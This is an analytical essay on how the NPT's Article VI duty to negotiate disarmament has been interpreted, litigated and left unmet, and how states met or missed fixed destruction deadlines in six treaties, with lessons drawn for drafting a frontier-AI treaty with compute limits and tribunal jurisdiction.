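The drafters left Article VI loose because a stricter version might have prevented agreement on the treaty. Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, describes how India and Sweden proposed "package deals" to an 18-nation committee in Geneva in the 1960s. States would renounce nuclear weapons only as part of an agreement that also banned nuclear tests, stopped the production of material for bombs and reduced the American and Soviet arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain replied that insisting on such measures would make a treaty impossible.

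In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts with no disarmament article. A month later Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed that the parties "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a list of specific goals. He called this an "imperfect obligation", but he thought that demanding immediate disarmament measures would amount to opposing the treaty. The superpowers kept his phrase but dropped his list in their draft of January 1968. Sweden then obtained small changes, including the words "at an early date", and the committee had its final wording by 11 March.

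Alva Myrdal, the Swedish negotiator, pressed hard for specific commitments but eventually conceded that it would "hardly be feasible in legal terms" to promise to reach agreements, since no government can guarantee what another will accept.

States without nuclear weapons also received an initial treaty term of only 25 years, so their sacrifice did not look permanent. In addition, members would meet every five years to review the treaty. British officials planned to tell West Germany that these reviews would let other countries "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear powers. Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden tried and failed to make a lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, and the review conferences have never had the power to impose a remedy.

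This history supports Ford on the central point, because the drafters considered specific disarmament duties and rejected them. But the nuclear powers expected reductions to follow. Harries quotes Fred Mulley, a British minister, telling the committee that the treaty would not last without some progress in disarmament. Ford (2010), in *Ford Responds to David Lowry*, dismissed Mulley's remarks as irrelevant because the text requires members only to pursue negotiations. That may be correct as law, but it leaves out much of what other governments thought they were getting.

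### The court's reading and the narrow one

In 1996 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split evenly on the hardest part of that question, and the president's casting vote decided it. But they unanimously found a duty to "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. They described this as an obligation to achieve "a precise result", which made it at least partly an obligation of result, although it looks like an obligation of conduct.

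Some of Ford's objections concern the court's authority. Advisory opinions don't bind states, and the UN General Assembly had not asked about Article VI, so he regards the passage as a side remark that may have exceeded the court's powers. These points are fair but may not matter much in practice, because a judge hearing a real case would probably start from what the whole court had already said.

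His objection from logic is harder to answer. An agreement requires at least two willing governments. If the United States offered deep cuts and Russia refused them, a duty to conclude an agreement would put both countries in breach. Taken literally, the duty might even oblige a government to accept a bad deal because its rival would offer nothing better.

More modestly, the duty to bring talks to a conclusion could mean that governments must negotiate in order to agree, and may not keep talks going for the sake of appearances. A state that stalled would then breach the duty, but a state that tried to agree and failed would not. The court had reasoned similarly in 1969, in a case about sea-bed boundaries in the North Sea, when it held that negotiations are not meaningful if a party insists on its own position without considering any change.

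Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, gives the disarmament promise more weight. His book *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* treats the treaty as a contract in which each side gave something in return for the other's commitments. The nuclear powers' early drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and the articles on peaceful technology and disarmament were added after other states joined the talks. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association accepted this history but accused Joyner of choosing his facts selectively. If Joyner is right, a serious breach of Article VI might give other members a legal complaint about the whole bargain, which they would have little basis for on the narrow reading.

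The narrow reading fits the text and the drafting record better, at least on whether states must reach an agreement. It still leaves a duty, and the nuclear-weapon states would now struggle to show that they are meeting it. In 2007 Ford could defend the American record by pointing to very large reductions since the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement for that year's review conference, reports that by spring 2026 no two of the five states were in active disarmament negotiations.

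Even so, finding a breach would not be simple. The American delegate told the conference that his government was ready for "the next generation of arms control". A tribunal would have to decide whether that was a real offer, and whether Russia and China were to blame for the lack of a response. Ford concedes that such judgements are "necessarily subjective", and asks what country would admit to negotiating in bad faith.

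### Who can take a nuclear power to court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, filed applications at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. The court can hear a case only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in advance, but the other six did not agree to appear. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the claims against them rested on customary law.

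On 5 October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without considering whether anyone had broken the duty. The majority held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed the cases, because the three governments could not have known that it was accusing them of a breach. The Marshall Islands had relied mainly on a speech it gave in February 2014 at a conference in Mexico, which Britain did not attend. In it, the country said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority found this too general because it did not single out any country's conduct.

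| Case against | No dispute existed | Case could not proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8 to 8, settled by the president's casting vote | 9 to 7 |
| India | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |
| Pakistan | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |

Six of the judges came from nuclear-armed countries, and all six voted with the majority each time. Several dissenters complained that the court had invented a stricter test than in earlier cases, when it had been willing to count the parties' arguments in court as evidence of a dispute.

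A government could easily pass the new test by sending a letter of complaint before it sued, but the other obstacles are larger. Judge Peter Tomka thought that a dispute with Britain did exist. He still voted to stop the case because, in his view, the court could not judge one state's efforts to negotiate without also judging those of absent nuclear powers. This is the same difficulty, that negotiation needs two willing parties.

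In February 2017 Britain made a second attempt much harder by changing its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states in the NPT also took part. A separate claim in the American courts failed that July, when an appeals court held that judges could not enforce Article VI and that the matter belonged to the president and Congress.

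Article VI formally binds the five nuclear-weapon states, but nobody can currently compel them to defend their compliance in court. The NPT has no clause that sends disputes to a court. If the drafters of an AI treaty want an enforceable duty, they will need to include consent to a tribunal's jurisdiction in the treaty, because a state that consents separately can withdraw that consent when a case looks likely.

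### Attempts to make the promise concrete

Without a court to interpret Article VI, members have tried to fill in its meaning at their review conferences. They had some success in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years were running out. They agreed to keep the treaty in force indefinitely, and in the same package adopted disarmament aims that included a nuclear test ban by 1996. They also passed a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. States without nuclear weapons gave up a lot in exchange for the disarmament aims, because the indefinite extension removed the treaty's limited term, which had worked as a political "pressure valve", in the words of Harries.

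In 2000 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Among the steps, the United States and Russia were to bring the START II arms treaty into force and preserve a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, and all members wanted a ban on producing material for bombs within five years. In 2002 the United States left the missile defence treaty and Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Negotiations on the production ban have never begun.

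The steps might still have had legal force. Under the Vienna Convention, a later agreement between a treaty's members about its meaning counts in interpreting the treaty. Ford accepts that the conference could have made such an agreement but argues that it didn't, since the steps appear in a report and are described only as practical. Some lawyers disagree, because the convention doesn't require such an agreement to take any particular form. Ford is probably right about most of the steps. Under one of them, for instance, states would place surplus bomb material under international inspection "as soon as practicable", a standard that a judge could hardly apply.

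The 2010 conference produced a longer plan, which the Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) describes as having 64 points covering disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. About a third concerned disarmament. The plan set no target number or date for reducing warheads, and the closest it came to a deadline was asking the nuclear-weapon states to report on their progress in 2014.

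No review conference has agreed on a substantive outcome since. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

In 2026 the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early and then revised it repeatedly in search of agreement. By the last version, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the drafters had removed or weakened:

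- references to the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not let the five keep nuclear weapons indefinitely
- criticism of states that are expanding or modernising their arsenals
- passages on a successor to New START and on pledges never to use nuclear weapons first
- a proposed halt to producing material for bombs

A reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons also disappeared. Earlier versions would have required the nuclear-weapon states to present reports and discuss them in open session in every five-year cycle. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the final text called for presentations only in the next cycle, moved them to a "private plenary" and dropped the discussion.

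Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations. The document would not have bound them, and Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already requires something close to what the language called for.

The immediate cause of the conference's failure was a paragraph about Iran, which the drafters had left in brackets to show that delegations still disagreed. It included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which had been under international inspection. Viet decided not to put the text forward, so no country had to block it openly.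 The United States then proposed adopting only the part about improving the review process, but Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran stopped that too.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that all three recent conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. The failures are therefore weak evidence that Article VI has collapsed. The nuclear powers' deletions from the 2026 draft before it failed are stronger evidence of how they now regard the promise to negotiate disarmament. According to Elbahtimy, many of the treaty's traditional supporters by then no longer cared whether the text passed.

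### How much of the fall in warheads is due to Article VI

A defender of Article VI can point out that nuclear arsenals have shrunk greatly. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in SIPRI's newest yearbook, estimates 12,187 in January 2026, 83% fewer. That total includes about 2,400 retired warheads that the United States and Russia have not yet dismantled.

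The timing suggests that Article VI caused only a small share of the fall, though nobody can say exactly how much. The world total rose over the treaty's first 16 years. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, the American arsenal peaked at 31,700 in 1966, two years before the treaty opened for signature, while the Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1986. Most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended.

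Some of the biggest cuts involved no negotiation. In the autumn of 1991 Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without signing a treaty. Ford notes that a state could technically fall short of a duty to negotiate by ending an arms race without talks, and technically comply by seeking talks in the middle of one. He sensibly thinks that ending the race is better.

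Article VI had some influence. The preambles to START and New START refer to it, and it has given officials who favour reductions an argument inside their own governments. But the two superpowers had their own strong reasons to cut, including the cost of the weapons and the fear of losing control of them as the Soviet Union broke up. When those reasons weakened, Article VI did not keep the reductions going. Kristensen and Korda find that the world total still falls only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and that new ones may soon outnumber those dismantled each year. Usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in 2025, the ninth annual rise in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

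### Whether the unmet promise made others leave or arm

If the leading states in a treaty ignore their half of the bargain, the other members may stop keeping theirs. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume they could fail to carry out Article VI while others went on observing the non-proliferation rules.

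There is little sign so far that frustration over disarmament has led states to leave the treaty or build a bomb. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, and it blamed American threats and the nuclear inspectors. India held out for disarmament commitments to the end, rejected the treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974, but it would have had reason to want a bomb whatever Article VI said. It had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. Harries notes that India was already moving towards a weapon by the mid-1960s.

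Most countries stayed in the treaty because it helped them, even though the promise of disarmament went unmet. Each wanted its neighbours not to have nuclear weapons, and Harries argues that this mattered more to them than the unfairness of letting five states keep theirs. Some also relied on American protection. West Germany and Japan pressed for a disarmament commitment in the 1960s while asking Washington for nuclear guarantees. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), written after the third failed conference, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment judged that the treaty was weakened but had not collapsed, and that its members still see it as essential.

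In his 2012 article *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Jeffrey Knopf examined the logic of the argument that disarmament helps non-proliferation, but did not test it statistically. He distinguished several ways disarmament might affect other states. It could make the non-proliferation bargain seem fairer or set an example, but it could also worry allies who depend on the disarming country's weapons. He concluded that disarmament probably helps non-proliferation, though only modestly, and that it is one influence among several.

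In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu asked instead whether joining the NPT itself made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because countries that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to accept such commitments. After they adjusted for this, members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

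If that result is right, the treaty restrained its members through decades in which the nuclear powers did not disarm. However, a government may have privately given up on a bomb shortly before it joined, and its record on other treaties would not reveal this. The study also can't show whether the treaty would have worked better if the five had kept their promise.

Resentment over slow disarmament contributed to the 2017 ban treaty and has also made some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty less cooperative. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out new non-proliferation restrictions, such as tougher inspections, until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Countries that feel cheated seem more likely to refuse new restrictions than to build a nuclear weapon.

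An AI treaty might have more trouble keeping its members than the NPT, which most countries stayed in because they benefited from their neighbours' restraint. That restraint would matter less if the main danger came from American and Chinese companies, so a broken promise by the leading countries would remove much of the benefit of membership.

### Article VI rewritten for AI

Suppose that drafters adapted Article VI to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time. The clause might read:

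> Each Party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to end the frontier AI race at an early date, and on reducing frontier AI capabilities under international control.

Five years later, State A leads in AI and State B is close behind. Their delegations have met twice a year. A has proposed freezing training runs at their present size, which would preserve its lead, while B wants to cut them to a tenth of that size. Meanwhile, both have made their largest runs a hundred times bigger. State C, which closed its programme when it joined the treaty, brings a case against A.

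A tribunal could rule against A if A had refused every invitation to meet, or if leaked documents showed that its delegation had orders to prevent an agreement. Without such evidence, the judges could not tell whether five years is later than "an early date". They would also have no clear basis for blaming either A or B for the deadlock, because each proposal suits the country that made it. The larger training runs might look like bad faith, but the clause doesn't forbid training while talks continue. C would get a hearing only if A had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction.

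Judges have been cautious in similar cases. In 1995 Greece and the country now called North Macedonia agreed to negotiate over that country's name. Sixteen years later they still had no agreement. Greece told the ICJ that the other government had not negotiated in good faith, but the court found that Greece had not proved this.

Now suppose the drafters add a date, a quantity and a judge. The figures here are only illustrations.

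> 1. From 1 January 2028, no Party shall carry out or permit a new training run above 10^25 FLOP.
> 2. The Parties shall agree on a lower limit by 1 January 2029. If they do not, the limit from that date shall be 10^24 FLOP.
> 3. A Party may bring an alleged breach before the Tribunal thirty days after sending a written complaint. By ratifying this treaty, each Party accepts the Tribunal's jurisdiction.

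C's case against A now depends largely on arithmetic. Suppose inspectors find that in the spring of 2028 a company in A used 20,000 H100-equivalents for a single 90-day training run. At 40% of their full rate, the chips perform about 8 × 10^18 operations a second (20,000 × 4 × 10^14). Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run used roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times the limit. A would be in breach whatever its motives, even if the inspectors' estimate were five times too high.

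Under the first clause, A benefits from a deadlock because it can keep training. Under the second paragraph here, the lower limit takes effect automatically if talks deadlock, so A has a reason to reach an agreement before the deadline. But B wanted the lower limit anyway and may now prefer to wait. Drafters could reduce that problem by choosing a fallback that neither leading state likes.

The third paragraph removes the obstacles that stopped the Marshall Islands' case. A letter is enough to establish a dispute, and A has consented to the tribunal by joining. The judges can also decide the case without B taking part, because A can exceed a limit by itself, whereas a failure to reach an agreement involves more than one state.

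A could still claim that the chips were running models for customers, or that the company had carried out several smaller runs, and the tribunal would then depend on how much the inspectors had been able to see. Better training methods could also make a permitted run as dangerous as a forbidden one used to be.

The greater difficulty is that the leading states may refuse to sign. The nuclear powers refused a firm commitment in the 1960s, and most other governments decided that a loose promise was better than no treaty. Drafters who met the same refusal could offer a later date or a smaller automatic cut, and either would still be worth more than another Article VI. If the leaders would accept only a duty to negotiate, the other states should not give up their own programmes permanently in return. A treaty that expired after five years unless those states agreed to renew it would let them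 check whether the leaders had reduced anything. It would also preserve the leverage that the NPT's members gave up in 1995, when they extended that treaty indefinitely.

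## Whether duties to destroy by a fixed date are met

A duty to destroy a stated quantity by a stated date is easier to judge than a duty to negotiate, because after the deadline a government either still has the thing or it doesn't. States have met some of these duties days early and others more than ten years late. The Soviet Union secretly enlarged one arsenal it had promised to destroy.

The table compares four weapons treaties with two agreements from outside arms control. One is a recommendation by World Health Organization (WHO) members to destroy the last laboratory stocks of the smallpox virus. The other is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

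| Case | What states owed, and by when | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Scrap all battleships and battlecruisers not on an agreed list, by February 1925 | No inspectors; governments notified one another | They scrapped the ships, then competed in cruisers |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Destroy 2,692 missiles by 1 June 1991 | American and Soviet inspectors | Both finished in May 1991; some Soviet-made missiles turned up in allied countries |
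| Chemical Weapons Convention | Destroy all stocks by 29 April 2007, or 2012 with an extension | OPCW inspectors | Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023; Syria hid part of its programme |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Destroy all stocks by 26 December 1975 | Nobody | The United States had already finished; the Soviet programme grew in secret |
| Smallpox virus | Destroy the last two stocks by 30 June 1999 (a recommendation) | WHO, for safe storage only | Russia and the United States still have them |
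| Montreal Protocol | Stop making CFCs by 1996 (developed countries) or 2010 (developing countries) | Yearly reports, and scientists measuring the air | Production almost ended; Russia was about five years late, and illegal production appeared in China |

### Warships scrapped by name

Article II of the Washington Naval Treaty (*Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922) let each power keep the battleships and battlecruisers, or "capital ships", that the treaty listed by name and required it to dispose of the rest. It could sink a ship, break it up or turn it into a target. The owner had six months from the treaty's entry into force in August 1923 to make each ship unfit for combat, and 18 months to finish disposing of it.

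The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided for no inspectors, but battleships were very hard to hide. The US Navy sank the unfinished *Washington* in November 1924. Japan sank the unfinished *Tosa* on 9 February 1925, eight days before the deadline.

Much of what the navies gave up was already out of date. The American list included 15 completed ships, all at least 13 years old, and 13 of them belonged to a type that the British battleship *Dreadnought* had made obsolete in 1906. But the list also included new ships, such as the *Washington*, which was about three-quarters complete. Governments gave up those ships largely to save money. The preamble in the American edition, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), gives one aim as "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament".

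The competition moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build, and the naval powers were soon building cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. However, Italy and Japan built cruisers well over the permitted weight and reported lower figures.

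The treaty also let navies convert a few of the condemned hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941. The scrapping clauses worked as written, but the conversion clause helped create the weapon that replaced the battleship. An AI treaty that capped only training might similarly steer money towards methods it did not cover, such as using far more computation to run a finished model on each problem.

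### Missiles destroyed under inspection

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The two countries had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the others, and they met both deadlines.

Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles at the start and watched crews burn, crush or explode them. They also kept a permanent watch at the gate of one missile factory in each country. But the treaty did not require either country to destroy its warheads, since the owner could remove the nuclear device before destroying the missile.

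In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned but which had not been counted. The Soviet Union replied that it had handed them over before it signed the treaty, so they were no longer Soviet missiles. A state could use the same excuse under an AI treaty if its companies moved chips or sent a copy of a model abroad shortly before the count. Drafters could prevent this by counting what each state held on a date before the talks began and requiring it to account for anything it had transferred since.

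The INF Treaty is an important case because the missiles it required the parties to destroy were not old. The United States had begun deploying its Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe only in late 1983. Russia later developed a new missile that the United States said was banned, and the treaty ended in 2019, but it still has the best record of any weapons treaty for meeting a duty to destroy weapons by a fixed date.

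### Chemical weapons, years late

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, of which Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. The convention required states to destroy 1% of their stockpiles within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. A state could ask for up to five more years, but no extension could run past 29 April 2012.

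Russia met the first target, destroying 1% of its stock, in April 2003, three years late. Both countries missed the final deadline in 2012, when the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia about 62%.

In December 2011, before the final deadline had passed, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let countries that would miss it continue destroying their weapons under closer reporting. None of the late countries lost its rights in the treaty's organisation. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than 16 years after the original deadline.

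The United States missed the date because of objections to how the weapons would be destroyed, not because it wanted to keep them. Congress had ordered the army in 1985, twelve years before the convention took effect, to destroy most of the stock by 1994. But people who lived near the storage depots feared the smoke from incinerators, so Congress made the army look for other methods. The plants in Colorado and Kentucky used those methods and were the last to finish.

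Russia's main problem was money. Germany, Britain and other countries helped to pay for its destruction plants, and the United States put about a billion dollars into the one at Shchuchye. Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, also needed American money. It was the first country to finish, in July 2007, but was still about ten weeks late.

Syria failed in a different way, which shows that inspectors can watch a state destroy everything it has declared without learning what it left out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last of them were destroyed by January 2016. According to OPCW investigators, the Syrian air force used sarin again in 2017. The OPCW kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration and still had 19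 open questions when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

Some governments suspect that Russia also left chemical weapons out of its declaration. Britain accused it of using an undeclared nerve agent, Novichok, in an attack in Salisbury in 2018, months after the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Russia denies having a Novichok programme.

### Biological weapons, with nobody checking

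The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975. Article II gave members nine months to destroy their biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. It did not require them to declare their stocks or let anyone observe the destruction. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had no biological weapons left to destroy, because the army had disposed of its stocks by 1973. President Nixon had ended the programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for such weapons in a country that had nuclear ones.

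At about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin later acknowledged the programme, and Finke's review of earlier treaties cites this as an example of a member admitting that it had broken the convention.

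From 1995, members tried to add inspections by negotiating a protocol with declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

An AI treaty would face the same objection, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. The history of the protocol suggests that states should agree on how to check compliance before any duty to destroy takes effect, because those that have already signed have little reason to accept inspections later.

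### The smallpox virus that two laboratories kept

WHO members confirmed in 1980 that smallpox had been eradicated, and by the mid-1980s all known stocks of the virus were in two centres, one American and one Russian. Destroying them would have taken very little work and the consent of only two governments.

A WHO committee recommended destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks by the end of 1993 and then proposed 30 June 1995, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999). Both dates passed without the stocks being destroyed. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, recommended destroying them on 30 June 1999, but only if the Assembly first made a further decision to go ahead. The 1999 date was therefore never a binding deadline, and those who wanted destruction had to secure that further decision.

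In a 1998 survey, 74 of the 79 countries that replied favoured destroying the smallpox virus, and only one was against. The experts on the committee were more divided. Five wanted to destroy the stocks in 1999, two wanted to wait and review the question in five years, and two wanted to keep them in case they proved useful to science. In May 1999 the World Health Assembly allowed the two centres to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest.

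The World Health Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (May 2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the smallpox virus for research and put off setting a new destruction date until members could agree on one. In 2011, after what Dawn called "a stormy discussion", the Assembly repeated that the virus should be destroyed but again set no date.

For a time, the scientific case for keeping the virus was shrinking. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that most of its advisers saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved, and that they disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. Most still wanted it for developing drugs. American regulators had approved the first smallpox drug in 2018, but the advisers thought it prudent to have a second that worked differently.

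Mpox, which is caused by a related virus, spread around the world in 2022. A senior WHO official recalled in January 2024 that before this outbreak the organisation had been under pressure to cut back its work on the whole family of viruses (WHO's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024)). At the same meeting, the American delegate said that countries should destroy the stocks only once the world was prepared for an outbreak and the stocks were no longer needed for research. Thailand's delegate still wanted them destroyed, and said that until then the countries that favoured keeping them should pay for cheap vaccines and drugs for developing countries.

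In its newest decision, made that May, the Assembly "endorsed the continuing retention" of the virus for research, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, and plans to review the matter in 2029 or sooner. A 2025 WHO progress report describes the decision more weakly, as members noting that research should continue. There is still no date for destruction.

Russia and the United States have kept their stocks of variola virus despite regular inspections. WHO sends experts to each laboratory roughly every two years, and its *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists visits to the Russian one in November 2025 and the American one in April and May 2026. The experts check whether the virus is stored safely, and their reports give neither government a reason to destroy it.

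Witnessed destruction worked where the owner had no use for the material. In January 2014 South Africa destroyed its stored fragments of smallpox virus DNA in front of WHO staff. That June, 16 vials turned up in an American government building, six of which contained live virus. After laboratory staff analysed the vials, witnesses watched them being destroyed. The American authorities had apparently been unaware of them for decades, so even an honest declaration can be wrong.

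New technology has since made destruction less useful. In 2016 scientists told WHO that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. WHO recommends that nobody be allowed to try to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and that no laboratory except the two with virus stocks be allowed to hold more than 20% of its genome, but governments have to write these recommendations into their own rules. If someone could rebuild the virus, destroying the last two stocks would no longer guarantee that it was gone. Deleting an AI model would likewise not guarantee that it was gone if the data and methods for training it survived.

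### The ozone treaty and its moving dates

As adopted in 1987, the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew, members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Members could move so quickly because Article 2 lets them change the dates and amounts for chemicals already on the list without a new treaty. They try to agree unanimously. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. The change binds every member after six months, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires countries to ratify an amendment.

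Since 1991 the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has covered the extra cost to developing countries of switching to other chemicals, for example by paying to re-equip a refrigerator factory. Developed countries have contributed more than $4 billion. China and India had refused to join the protocol without this kind of help. After members agreed to create the fund, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

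Under the Montreal Protocol, each government reports its own production and trade every year, and no inspectors visit the factories. Scientists can, however, compare the reports with the amount of each chemical in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They took further measurements and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Members have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the protocol originally set out to end.

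Russia missed the 1996 deadline to stop making CFCs because its economy had collapsed. It stopped at the end of 2000, after foreign governments had paid through the World Bank to close the plants.

The Montreal Protocol ended production of ozone-depleting chemicals but, unlike the weapons treaties, mostly left existing stocks alone, so old refrigerators could keep running until they wore out. Similarly, the MIRI draft agreement on AI would stop large new training runs but let people keep using existing models. This is riskier for AI than for the ozone layer, because an existing model could help someone build a more dangerous one.

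### Why some states met the date

Six cases are too few for statistics, and governments chose what went into each agreement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. If so, meeting a deadline may show only that states had already decided to give up what they agreed to destroy.

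The American record fits the pattern of states destroying what they no longer want. The United States abandoned biological weapons before it had any duty to, and it ordered the destruction of its chemical weapons twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Most of the finished battleships it scrapped in the 1920s were obsolete. It still wants its smallpox virus and has kept it.

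The Biological Weapons Convention comes close to a controlled comparison. The Soviet Union and the United States had to destroy their weapons by the same date, and neither faced inspections, but only the Soviet Union cheated. The absence of inspection can't explain that difference. The two governments differed in how useful they thought the weapons were. Inspection might still have deterred the Soviet programme or exposed it earlier, so its absence probably mattered in the Soviet case, though it made no difference to US compliance.

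Inspection alone does not make governments destroy what they have agreed to destroy. WHO inspects the smallpox laboratories, which still hold the virus. OPCW inspectors recorded the American and Russian delays in destroying chemical weapons but could not shorten them. Navies scrapped their battleships and companies stopped making CFCs without inspectors, because other countries could see the ships and measure CFCs in the atmosphere. Governments need to know whether others are complying, but they can sometimes find out without on-site inspections.

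States have agreed to eliminate things that were still wanted, including the INF missiles, which were new, and CFCs, which were profitable. In both cases, the owners had substitutes. The United States and the Soviet Union could still reach the same targets with bombers, long-range rockets and missiles on submarines. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to profit from the replacements.

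The Montreal Protocol also suggests that a poor substitute can delay a phase-out. Developed countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests, by 2005, except for critical uses. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had nothing as good. That year the members let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount, and the exempted amount took more than ten further years to fall close to zero. The treaty, the reporting rules and the government were the same as for CFCs, so the difficulty of replacing the chemical is the most likely reason for the delay.

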